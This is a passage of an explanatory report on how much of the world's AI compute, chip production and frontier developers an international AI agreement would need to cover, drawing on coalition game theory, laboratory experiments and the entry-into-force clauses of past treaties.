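# How much of the world's AI compute, chipmaking and frontier labs an international AI agreement must cover

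## What a participation threshold is and what it can be measured in

An international agreement on frontier AI would be a treaty, or something close to one, in which states accept limits on the most capable AI systems and the computing power behind them. It would bind only the states that join. A participation threshold is the level of membership at which such an agreement starts to matter. Much of the confusion about the subject comes from mixing up the several things "matter" can mean here.

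No international agreement limits AI development yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that neither step would restrain development, and that neither includes enforcement or verification. In November President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, while a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called for an urgent pause in advanced development. If governments negotiate limits, some will probably stay out, so the drafters will have to decide how many states, and which ones, must join for the limits to be worth having.

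### Three thresholds

The coalition means the states that the agreement binds. Coverage means the share of a stated total, such as computing power, that is under the agreement's rules and that somebody can check. A state that ratifies the agreement but admits no inspectors to its data centres enlarges the coalition without adding to coverage.

The entry-into-force threshold is the set of ratifications that a treaty's text requires before it binds anyone. InforMEA's *Entry into force* defines entry into force as the time when an agreement becomes legally binding on the states that have consented to it. Drafters choose the threshold and write it into a minimum participation clause. According to the IPCC's *International Climate Change Agreements*, the clause sometimes requires particular countries to ratify, and treaties usually end up with more parties than the clause requires. So the clause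 is poor evidence of how many members a treaty needs to work.

The joining threshold is the coverage above which a state or company gains more by joining than by staying out. It depends on each state's incentives and can differ from one state to the next. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a large emitter that expects enough others to cut their emissions. Cutting is then in its own interest too, because its cuts help to prevent a catastrophe. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, applies the same reasoning to AI in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Treaty designers cannot set the threshold directly, but they can move it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances did so by threatening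 to restrict trade with non-parties, which *Earth stewardship* counts among the reasons for its success.

The effectiveness threshold is the coverage above which the agreement achieves its stated aim. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the strict principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. The principle is about enforcement, but it also applies to membership, because a non-member with enough chips to do what the agreement prohibits can undermine it however many states have joined.

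A hypothetical example shows how far apart the thresholds can be. Six states own the world's 100 units of AI compute: A has 40, B 30, C 12, D 8, E 6 and F 4. They negotiate a treaty against one kind of dangerous system that takes more than 10 units to train. The treaty enters into force once four states ratify it, and any state that ratifies earlier follows the limits in the meantime. A state benefits from membership only if the limits cover at least 60 units, because below that it loses more by falling behind unrestricted rivals than it gains in safety. The treaty achieves its purpose once it covers 90 units, because the states outside it could not then train the system even if they pooled all their compute.

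If C, D, E and F ratify, the treaty becomes law and covers 30 units. Its members would be better off leaving, and A and B can train whatever they like.

Suppose instead that only A and B ratify. Coverage is 70, so each of the other four would gain by joining. The treaty has no legal force until two of them do, and C alone has enough compute to build the system.

In this example, a treaty could work without being in force or worth joining if its drafters had a different aim. Under the original aim this seems impossible, because no coalition can cover 90 units without covering 60. But suppose the drafters only want to slow the leader down, and A is the only state with a company at the frontier. A's 40 units are then enough. If A and F ratify, perhaps because their voters insist on it, the treaty covers 44 units. The leader slows down, although no outsider has a reason to join and the treaty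 is still two ratifications short of entering into force.

The effectiveness threshold fell from 90 to 40 percent when the aim changed, so nobody can set it without first specifying what the agreement is for. The percentage also stands in for an absolute amount, the outside capacity, which is the number of units of compute the agreement doesn't cover. If the world's compute doubles to 200 units and the dangerous system still takes just over 10, coverage of 90 percent leaves 20 units outside, which is more than enough to build it.

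### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best in the world at a given moment, and a frontier developer is a company whose best model is within a stated number of months of the world's best. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that of GPT-2, from 2019, at about 10²¹.

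Developers increasingly keep such figures to themselves, but outsiders can still estimate them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that the research organisation Epoch AI bases its estimates on the hardware a developer used and how long it ran, or on the number of operations implied by a model's design and training data. Where it can do neither, it infers compute from test scores, which is much rougher.

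Nvidia's H100 chip, which dates from 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second at top speed in low-precision 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a single H100 would need more than 300 years to do all the computation used to train GPT-4. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need some 1,200 of them, and in practice several times more, because real training runs do not sustain top speed. Frontier projects have since grown to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch analysis that attributes about 40 percent of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, a third to longer runs and the rest to better chips.

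The chips are specialised for doing many calculations in parallel, and they have to work together in one facility or a few closely linked ones, so the buildings are large and the costs are high. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as a frontier training run on it. Hardware therefore appeals to treaty drafters, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres but have no similar way to check ideas.

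A limit can apply to total operations (FLOP) or to speed (FLOP per second, written FLOP/s), and Koopmanschap and Barten allow for both. Total FLOP measures the computation used in a training run, and FLOP/s measures how fast a machine computes. A tenth of the chips takes ten times as long to reach the same total, so a small machine can still complete a large run. An agreement that caps total FLOP therefore has to provide for monitoring even clusters too small to exceed the cap quickly.

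Stocks of chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes as a comparison of each chip's performance with that of the H100. Epoch AI bases the conversion on speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For example, the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, reportedly performs 512 trillion operations per second, so it counts as 0.26 H100e. Epoch tracks the main data-centre chips of six designers and leaves out gaming cards and smaller makers of AI chips. It thinks the AI chips it omits provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100e and finds that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

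H100e measures arithmetic speed, which matters a great deal for training, but running a finished model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A coalition's share of H100e may therefore be a better measure of its ability to train a frontier model than of its ability to run many copies of one.

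### Three totals

Epoch AI describes the supply chain for AI chips, which begins with a designer such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei. Most designers own no factories and send their plans to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. To print features smaller than a virus onto silicon, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component, and TSMC joins it to the processor in a single package. Huawei's chips come from a separate manufacturing chain, which developed after American export controls cut the company off from TSMC. The finished chips go into data centres, where their owners use them or rent them out to AI developers.

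Drafters can measure coverage at several points along this chain. One option is the installed stock of compute, in H100e. This is the most direct measure of what anyone could train now, but it doesn't settle which state a chip should be counted under. A data centre may stand in one country, belong to a company from another and serve a developer from a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own. An agreement has to specify whether it counts chips by location, owner or user.

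Chip production is a flow, with separate totals for design, fabrication, memory and lithography. A coalition that controls all of any indispensable stage can decide who gets new chips, even if it controls little of the other stages, but this gives it no control over chips already sold. Those chips' share of the world's stock shrinks fairly quickly while the industry is growing. If the stock multiplies by 3.3 in a year, chips less than a year old make up about 70 percent of it at the year's end. If growth stopped, perhaps because of the agreement itself, old chips would matter for longer. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it.

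Drafters can instead count frontier developers. There are only a handful, and they decide what to train, so rules that bind them directly govern that decision. But the count is coarse, since with ten companies on the list, one refusal lowers coverage by ten percentage points. It also depends on the number of months used to define the frontier, and it misses any newcomer that has bought the chips but not yet trained the model.

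A state can have a large share of one of these totals and none of another because each requires different assets. Fabrication takes decades of know-how. Hosting compute takes electricity, land and money, which a state can have without ever having made a chip. Frontier development takes researchers and capital, and the developer can rent its machines abroad. Taiwan and the Netherlands are indispensable to chipmaking, yet neither is among the seven places for which Stanford HAI gives counts of the notable AI models of 2025. A treaty without them could include every frontier developer and still have no control over the supply of new chips.

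### What the agreement is for

The most demanding aim is to stop any dangerous system from appearing anywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has this aim. Under its proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and gain assurance that neither they nor anyone else is advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. One sufficiently equipped outsider would defeat this aim, so the most important measure is how much capacity remains outside the agreement. Covering a high percentage of the world's capacity is not enough if the remainder could support a single forbidden training run.

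An agreement to slow the leading AI developers needs less participation. The Center for American Progress urged Washington and Beijing to do something of this kind in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The coalition must include the frontier developers and the states that can regulate them, but it can leave out many weaker actors until one of them catches up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers such a case, in which the NATO states and China agree to cap training compute while some non-signatories keep a much smaller but real capability. Finke notes that the cap would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models it allows.

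A coalition may also want to keep outsiders a set time behind. It can pursue this without their consent, mainly through its control of chip production. American export controls are a current example, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) describes them as a strategy to deny China powerful AI compute. This aim is measured in months of lead rather than percentages. Finke imagines a laggard outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's cap and starts to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which would let the signatories leave in time to stay ahead. Keeping outsiders behind is in tension with stopping dangerous systems everywhere, because a state that cannot buy chips has a reason to learn to make them, as Huawei's separate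 supply chain suggests.

Common standards, meaning shared rules for testing, securing and releasing models, are the mildest aim. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the powers an international body would need for aims of this sort. To harmonise regulation, the body would have to set standards and help states apply them. To manage geopolitical rivalry, it would also have to monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips. Standards have no sharp effectiveness threshold, since each additional member makes them somewhat more useful and no single absence makes them useless. That makes wide membership easier to get. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) calls the first genuinely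 global agreement among such a wide range of advanced AI companies. But standards with partial membership give only partial protection. Ho and colleagues point out that people can use AI products across borders and accidents can spread across them, so a state that applies the standards faithfully is still exposed to developers elsewhere that do not.

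## When it pays a state to join a coalition

When some states restrain dangerous AI development, the states that refuse also become safer, without the burden of restraining their own. Economists call this free-riding and have studied it mostly in environmental treaties, where a country that keeps polluting still benefits when its neighbours pay for cleaner air. Their models show when a state gains by joining, and therefore what determines the joining threshold.

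Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, gives three conditions for a stable agreement: every member is better off than it would be with no agreement, no member gains by leaving, and no member gains by staying and breaking the rules. An agreement has to meet these conditions because no world authority can force a state to join or comply.

### Internal and external stability

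A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Suppose all states are alike. Let P(k) be what each member gets when the coalition has k members, and Q(k) what each outsider gets. The two conditions are:

- internal stability: P(k) ≥ Q(k − 1)
- external stability: Q(k) > P(k + 1)

A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a coalition with one member fewer, hence the k − 1. An outsider that joins makes the coalition one larger, hence the k + 1. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, use the same conditions in a form that allows states to differ. They assume that a state joins when it is indifferent, so only the first inequality permits a tie.

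Neither condition tests whether a state is better off than it would be with no treaty. A state that is far better off can still gain by leaving if the other members would keep the treaty going.

### Ten identical states

Suppose ten identical states are each deciding whether to restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 2.5 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that acted alone would lose 1.5 overall, so none does. If all ten restrained their developers, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

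Members of a coalition decide together and do what is best for the group. A coalition of two would not choose restraint, because each member would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, but a coalition of three would, because each member would get 0.5.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get | All ten states together get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 22.5 |
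| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 8 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 | 75 |

A coalition of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two give up restraint and the leaver drops from 0.5 to zero. An outsider has no reason to join, because it gets 3 outside and would get 1.5 as the fourth member. Any member of a coalition of four would likewise gain by leaving, because the other three would carry on. Members also gain by leaving at every larger size up to ten, so states acting in their own interest end up with a total of 22.5 when 75 was possible.

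The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found in two different models that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. The ten-state example is a case of the simpler model in his *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), which gives a general rule. If restraint costs a state K and gives every state B, the stable coalition has the smallest whole number of members above K/B. All N states stay in only if N ≤ K/B + 1. Here K/B is 2.5, so full cooperation would be stable in a world of three states but not four.

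Full cooperation among ten states becomes stable if each has to give up more to restrain itself. If each gives up 9.5, nine members would take a net loss of 0.5 each by continuing without the tenth, so every member is indispensable and nobody leaves. But each of the ten then gains only 0.5 from the agreement, and the total gain falls from 75 to 5. Barrett concludes more generally that a treaty can hold all the world's states only when they have little to gain from it.

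That conclusion depends on the shape of the payoffs. Karp and Sakamoto examine another standard model, in which states choose how much to pollute, not just whether to pollute. In that model, a stable coalition can include anywhere from two states to all of them, depending on how steeply the cost of cutting pollution rises, and its size has no fixed relation to the gains from cooperation. They also point out that states do conclude agreements, citing a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements, including amendments and protocols, between 1800 and 2018.

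The number of treaties doesn't show how much they require of states, though. When Finus wrote, the framework convention on climate change had 186 parties, but only 38 industrialised countries had originally accepted emission ceilings under its Kyoto Protocol, and the United States had since withdrawn. He adds that the few studies of such treaties' effects found that countries made cuts close to those they would have made anyway. If AI follows this pattern, states will join an agreement on common standards much more readily than one that caps training compute.

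### A rule that nothing binds until everyone joins

Drafters could try to secure full cooperation by having the treaty bind nobody until all ten states have ratified it. A state that stays out would then get 0, because no other state would restrain its own developers, and a state that joins would get 7.5. In theory, this makes a coalition of all ten states stable.

If one state refuses anyway, the other nine get nothing by sticking to the rule but 6.5 each by signing a new treaty among themselves, so they would prefer the new treaty. A state that foresees this will refuse, expecting to get 9 as the only outsider. In Barrett's terms, the threat is individually rational but not collectively rational. No single state would gain by restraining itself while the others carry out the threat, but all nine would gain by agreeing to drop it.

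A threat avoids this problem only if the remaining states would want to carry it out. In the example, the minimum would have to be three, because two states have no reason to go ahead alone, but a coalition of three would have formed without any rule. Treaties usually gain more members than their participation clauses require, so Barrett suspects that most of these clauses help states to coordinate and do little to deter free-riders. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) starts from the related problem that states hesitate to cooperate when they are unsure whether others will. A participation clause reassures a state that it won't be restrained alone.

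How the other states would respond to a refusal matters more than the wording of the rule. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, compare a rule of unanimity, a rule of partial participation, and a rule that tries unanimity first and falls back on partial participation if that fails. In the ten-state example, a fallback to three members would give no state a reason to block unanimity, because a state that did so would get at most 3, well below the 7.5 it gave up. A fallback to eight members could give a state a reason to block it, because a state that expected to be left out of the eight would expect to get 8 instead of 7.5.

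Repeated negotiation can also make the threat more believable. Karp and Sakamoto study states that can abandon an agreement at any time and negotiate again, without knowing which coalition will form next. To apply their reasoning to the ten states, suppose each state values next year's payoffs at 90 percent of this year's. Each also believes that every new round has an even chance of producing the full agreement, which would last, and that otherwise another three-member coalition will form and soon break up. Reopening the talks is then worth as much to a state as receiving 7.0 every year.

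If one state leaves the full agreement, the other nine reopen the talks, because carrying on without it would give them only 6.5 a year each. The leaver gets 9 for one year and then has to negotiate again, which is worth about 7.2 a year overall, less than the 7.5 it would have got by staying. But if the states give each new round of talks only a one-in-ten chance of success, reopening is worth about 5.0 a year, so the nine carry on and the leaver gets 9 every year.

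Karp and Sakamoto call the attitude that supports large agreements "sober optimism". States have to be hopeful enough to abandon a mediocre agreement, but not so hopeful that they also abandon a good one to try to free-ride on the next. This result is less pessimistic than Barrett's, but the stable size of an agreement then depends on beliefs that a treaty's drafters can only partly influence.

### When states choose the minimum themselves

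Minimum participation clauses are puzzling because the states that agree to them know they will be tempted to free-ride. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, explain this with a three-stage game. States first agree on the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. Some but not all states join, and the minimum holds the coalition together because the treaty would lapse if a signatory dropped out. In the 2003 version of the paper, Carraro and colleagues conclude that even states that do not intend to sign will often agree to the rule.

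In the ten-state example, an outsider gets 3 if there is no minimum number of members. If the minimum is eight, the two states left outside get 8 each. A state that plans to free-ride therefore wants a high minimum, as long as the others can reach it without that state.

A state that doesn't know whether it will end up inside or outside the coalition has a reason to vote for a larger minimum membership. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, assume that each player believes it is as likely as any other to become a member. In the ten-state example, a coalition of s members gives every state a benefit of s, and each state has an s/10 chance of being a member and giving up 2.5. Its expected payoff is s − 2.5 × s/10, or 0.75s. This payoff is 2.25 with three members and 7.5 with ten, so every state votes for a minimum of ten.

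In both models, the minimum is fixed once the states have chosen it. Nobody can propose a smaller treaty after a state refuses to join, so neither model tests whether the other nine would really abandon the treaty.

Real states also differ from one another. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) lets unequal states choose the participation rule and finds that requiring full participation would be efficient, meaning that it would produce the largest total gain. An individual state could still lose by joining.

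Suppose the tenth state has the leading AI company and worries less about the risks. It loses 6 by restraining itself and gains only 0.5 from each state's restraint, including its own. If all ten states join, it gains 5 and loses 6, so it refuses, and an all-or-nothing rule gives it a veto. But its restraint would be worth 1 to each of the other nine, or 9 in total, more than the 6 it loses, so the nine can compensate it for joining and still be better off.

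How much the nine states must pay the tenth to join depends on what happens if it refuses. If the treaty would collapse, the tenth state gets 0 by refusing, so a payment of 1 is enough. If the nine would go ahead anyway, it gets 4.5 by refusing, so they must pay 5.5. A believable rule that the treaty collapses without the tenth state therefore saves the nine 4.5 in payments, even though the same states join either way.

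Bargaining power also affects which participation rule a state wants. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of delegates to the climate negotiations, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large minimum memberships. A small state can do little on its own to get a large one to join, so it has good reason to want a treaty that takes effect only once many states have joined.

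### Participation rules in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested their model on 72 people in groups of six, who played for 20 rounds with the same partners. In every round, each player had 10 units and could give them up to contribute to a public good. In half of the groups every contribution benefited the whole group, so the best outcome was for all six to join. In the rest, contributions after the third added nothing, so it was best for three to join and three to free-ride. In some groups every player got 4.5 units from each useful contribution, and in others half the players got 5 and half got 4. This difference in payoffs had little effect.

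The players first voted on a minimum membership, and could see each other's choices while they voted. The number with the most votes became the minimum. They then decided one at a time whether to join, knowing how many others had joined or refused. If too few joined, nobody contributed. In theory, players who care only about their own money should vote for the best size, six or three, and then form a coalition of exactly that size.

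| | Best size: six members | Best size: three members |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the best size won the vote | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Coalitions that then formed under that rule | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Rounds with a coalition under any rule | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Earnings as a share of the possible maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The rule worked well when everyone had to contribute. For comparison, McEvoy and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no vote on a minimum, in which players earned 60.5, 57.9 and 22 percent of the maximum. The 22 percent comes from *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), which found that few players joined when members had to maximise their joint benefit.

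The three-member coalitions failed because players blocked them. Blocking cost a player money, because each member gained 3.5, but each of the three outsiders gained 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the blocking to a dislike of inequality. They model it by subtracting from a player's payoff a multiple of the average amount by which the other five players are ahead. Each outsider is 10 ahead of a member, which averages 6 across the other five players, so anyone with a multiple above about 0.58 would rather have no coalition. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the coalition had voted for the three-member rule, apparently hoping that the coalition would form without them.

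McEvoy and Stranlund (2020) return to this behaviour with a model in which players who dislike inequality can block a coalition that would leave them better off. This suggests that a government might reject an AI treaty that benefits it on balance if the treaty leaves a rival free to develop AI. A treaty that only a few leading states have to join would be the most vulnerable to such refusals.

These numbers are rough because they come from twelve groups, three for each version of the game. The researchers later repeated the experiment with groups that changed between rounds, and players again often blocked the smaller coalitions. The design has more important limits. Players knew every payoff exactly, the software collected the contributions of everyone who had joined, and a group that missed its minimum could not set a lower one in the same round. The high success rate of the six-member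 rule is therefore evidence that people will join when the threat is certain, but the experiment did not test whether nine states would carry out the threat.

### From free-riding to tipping

The threat to abandon a treaty is weak because carrying it out would hurt the states that make it. A penalty aimed at the outsider can hurt them less. Suppose each member of the ten-state coalition restricts trade with outsiders. Each member's restrictions lower every outsider's payoff by 0.3, and we assume for now that they don't affect the members' own payoffs. With k members, an outsider gets k − 0.3k if it stays out and (k + 1) − 2.5 if it joins, so the gain from joining is 0.3k − 1.5.

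An outsider loses 0.3 by joining a coalition of four, breaks even by joining one of five, and gains 0.3 by joining one of six. Each further member makes joining more attractive to the rest, so the coalition grows to ten. It stays at ten because a state that left would get 9 − 2.7 = 6.3 instead of 7.5. A coalition of three is also stable, because a fourth state would get 1.5 by joining and 2.1 by staying out. The ten states can therefore settle at either size, depending on whether five of them can be brought in together.

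The joining threshold in this example, also called the critical mass or tipping point, is five members. Thomas Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), which Barrett cites, made this reasoning familiar to social scientists. A smaller penalty per member raises the critical mass, and if the penalty is too small, no coalition is large enough to make joining worthwhile. At 0.15 per member, even nine members impose a penalty of only 1.35, less than the 1.5 a state saves by staying out.

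Barrett thinks that countries can in some cases credibly threaten trade sanctions, like those of the Montreal Protocol, when they can't credibly threaten to abandon the treaty. The economist William Nordhaus applied the same principle in proposing a climate club, whose members limit their emissions and put tariffs on imports from non-members. According to Karp and Sakamoto, he used one of the simplest models to conclude in 2015 that countries might need trade sanctions to solve climate change.

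Sanctions usually also hurt the states that impose them, which limits how large a sanction they can credibly threaten. If one of the ten states leaves, the threat is credible only if the other nine would rather punish it than forgive it. Barrett warns that deterring free-riding may require large sanctions, which may not be credible.

A club can also offer benefits only to its members. Restraint by members makes outsiders safer too, but members could sell advanced chips only to each other. If each existing member gives a joining state access to chips worth 0.3 to it, the state gains 0.3k − 1.5 by joining, the same as under the penalty. The main difference is that members have to keep supplying the benefit for as long as the treaty lasts, whereas they seldom have to use a penalty that works.

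### A joining threshold for AI developers

Barrett argues that a treaty which deters states from leaving will also deter them from cheating, because a cheater can do no more harm than a state that leaves. But his model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. A developer that secretly trains a prohibited model might keep the benefits of membership and gain an advantage, so an agreement on AI has to deal with cheating separately.

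An informal model from August 2026 does so for a company that can stay outside an agreement, join and follow the rules, or join and cheat. Its author disclaims formal training in game theory and computer science, and describes the inputs as illustrative. Staying outside counts as zero. Following the rules costs C. A developer that breaks the rules risks a sanction that costs it F, and an honest developer suffers the same sanction by mistake with probability p. Membership is worth V0 when coverage is zero and V0 + ΔV when coverage is complete, and in between its value rises in a straight line. At coverage c, an honest developer therefore gains V0 + ΔV·c − C − p·F by joining. The gain is zero at:

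c* = (C + p·F − V0) / ΔV

This formula gives the joining threshold, including the critical mass in the ten-state example. There, joining leaves a state a net 1.5 worse off before the penalty is counted, and the penalty adds 3 to the relative value of membership as coverage goes from zero to complete. The threshold is therefore 1.5/3, or one half, which is five of the ten states.

With the author's inputs, C is 0.20, p is 0.06, F is 1.46, V0 is 0 and ΔV is 0.80. The threshold is (0.20 + 0.0876)/0.80, or 0.36, so a developer would join once the agreement covered more than 36 percent of the relevant capacity.

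The sanction, F, must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the example, cheating brings an extra gain of 0.35, hiding it reduces the payoff by 0.10, and cheating is sanctioned half of the time, so F must be at least 1.02. But a larger F also raises c*, because honest developers fear being punished by mistake. Inspectors who catch more cheats and accuse fewer honest developers avoid this trade-off, because they make both cheating and staying outside less attractive.

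The 36 percent threshold is illustrative, not an estimate. It would be 72 percent if ΔV were half as large. Even the sanction of 1.46 depends on coverage, because the author chose it to make joining and compliance equally attractive at 60 percent coverage.

The threshold depends as much on the assumption that the value of membership rises in a straight line with coverage as on the inputs. If the added value of membership instead grows with the square of coverage, so that early members gain little and late ones a lot, the threshold rises to 60 percent with the other inputs unchanged. If it grows with the square root, because the first members bring most of the benefit, the threshold falls to 13 percent. For an agreement against a single dangerous system, the threshold may be close to complete coverage, because assurance may be worth little until almost every developer able to build the system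 is inside. Assurance would then resemble what economists call a weakest-link good, where the least careful party determines everyone's safety.

More seriously, the model assigns outsiders a payoff of zero at every level of coverage. In Barrett's model, by contrast, outsiders gain as much from each new member as the members do, which is why they stay out. The formula is correct only if V measures how much more a developer gets inside the coalition than outside. Shared safety doesn't add to that difference because outsiders get it too, so V can rise with coverage only through benefits that members can withhold, such as market access or chips.

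In a race, V might even fall, because an unrestrained company gains customers and talent as more of its rivals accept limits. If this advantage grows to 0.40 (half of ΔV) at full coverage, the threshold doubles to 72 percent. If it grows to 0.80, joining isn't worthwhile at any level of coverage. An agreement without substantial benefits for members or penalties for outsiders could therefore become less attractive to join as it grows.

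The model also considers one developer at a time and assumes that its decision to join doesn't change coverage, which is more realistic for a small company than for a great power. In the earlier example of six states with 100 units of compute, A owned 40. If the joining threshold were 36 percent, A would cross it by joining alone, whereas F, with 4 units, would have to wait for others. B and E, with 30 and 6 units, would each lose by joining alone but could reach the threshold exactly by joining together. Whether a coalition can start therefore depends on how compute is divided among states and whether a few large ones will commit at the same time.

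## How treaties set the conditions for entry into force

An entry-into-force clause lets a state ratify early without restraining itself alone. A government signs the text, gets whatever approval its constitution requires, and deposits an instrument of ratification with the depositary, which is the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records.

An ordinary entry-into-force clause protects states only while they are joining. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start, unless its text provides otherwise. The clause therefore can't hold a coalition together as the minimum does in the model of Carraro and colleagues. Drafters who want that effect have to add a separate clause that ends the treaty if membership falls too low.

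Some entry-into-force clauses require only a certain number of ratifications. Others also require the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of the regulated activity, name particular states that must ratify, or set separate thresholds for two sides of an industry.

| Kind of rule | Treaty | What the clause requires | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Council of Europe AI convention | "five signatories, including at least three member States of the Council of Europe" | May 2024 | Not by mid-June 2026 |
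| Count and share | Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 11 ratifications and "at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption" | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Count and share | Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55 parties and, among industrialised parties, "at least 55 per cent of the total carbon dioxide emissions for 1990" | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Count and share | Paris Agreement (climate) | 55 parties and "at least an estimated 55 per cent" of global greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |
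| Named states | Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 18 states, including "at least three of the following States" from a list of five | October 1956 | July 1957 |
| Named states | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The three depositary governments and "forty other States signatory to this Treaty" | June 1968 | March 1970 |
| Named states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | "ratification by all States listed in Annex 2 to this Treaty" | September 1996 | Not in force |
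| Two-sided test | Hong Kong ship-recycling convention | 15 states, "not less than 40 per cent" of world shipping tonnage, and recycling volume of "not less than 3 per cent" of their own fleets | May 2009 | June 2025 |

The wording of the clause explains only part of the difference in waiting times, because governments also ratify undemanding treaties faster than demanding ones.

### A plain count

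The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. According to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification. The depositary needs only a list of ratifications to apply such a rule.

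A treaty that needs only a set number of states to enter into force is also hard to block. If n states might join and the treaty needs k of them, stopping it takes n − k + 1 refusals. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. Leaving aside the requirement about member states, 17 of them would have to decline to ratify to keep the number below five.

Even so, ratification has been slow. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified on 15 May 2026. That counts towards the five required ratifications, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, since the EU is not one. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which already includes Albania's signature, shows no date of entry into force beside the EU's ratification.

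Five states can safely bring this convention into force alone, because a government that promises to respect human rights in its own use of AI loses little to a rival that has made no such promise. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes a trade-off in the negotiations between a demanding text and one that many states would accept. The European Commission and many EU governments put broad participation first. The resulting text exempts most private-sector activity and national-security uses, and China took no part.

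The same clause in a treaty capping training compute could bind states before their main rivals had accepted any limits. Five states with no frontier developer could bring the cap into force, but it would not bind any frontier developer. If one of the five did have a frontier developer, that company would have to obey the cap while its competitors in other states did not.

Requiring only a set number of ratifications can still put pressure on large states, because the treaty can go ahead without them. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65. Hungary deposited the 65th in October 1996, which meant the convention would enter into force 180 days later, even though neither the United States nor Russia, which had the two largest declared stockpiles, had ratified it. The United States ratified in April 1997, four days before the convention entered into force, and Russia followed in November.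 The United States had good reason not to be late, because latecomers would have had no say in setting up the inspectorate and would have faced limits on trade in some chemicals.

### A count plus a share of the activity

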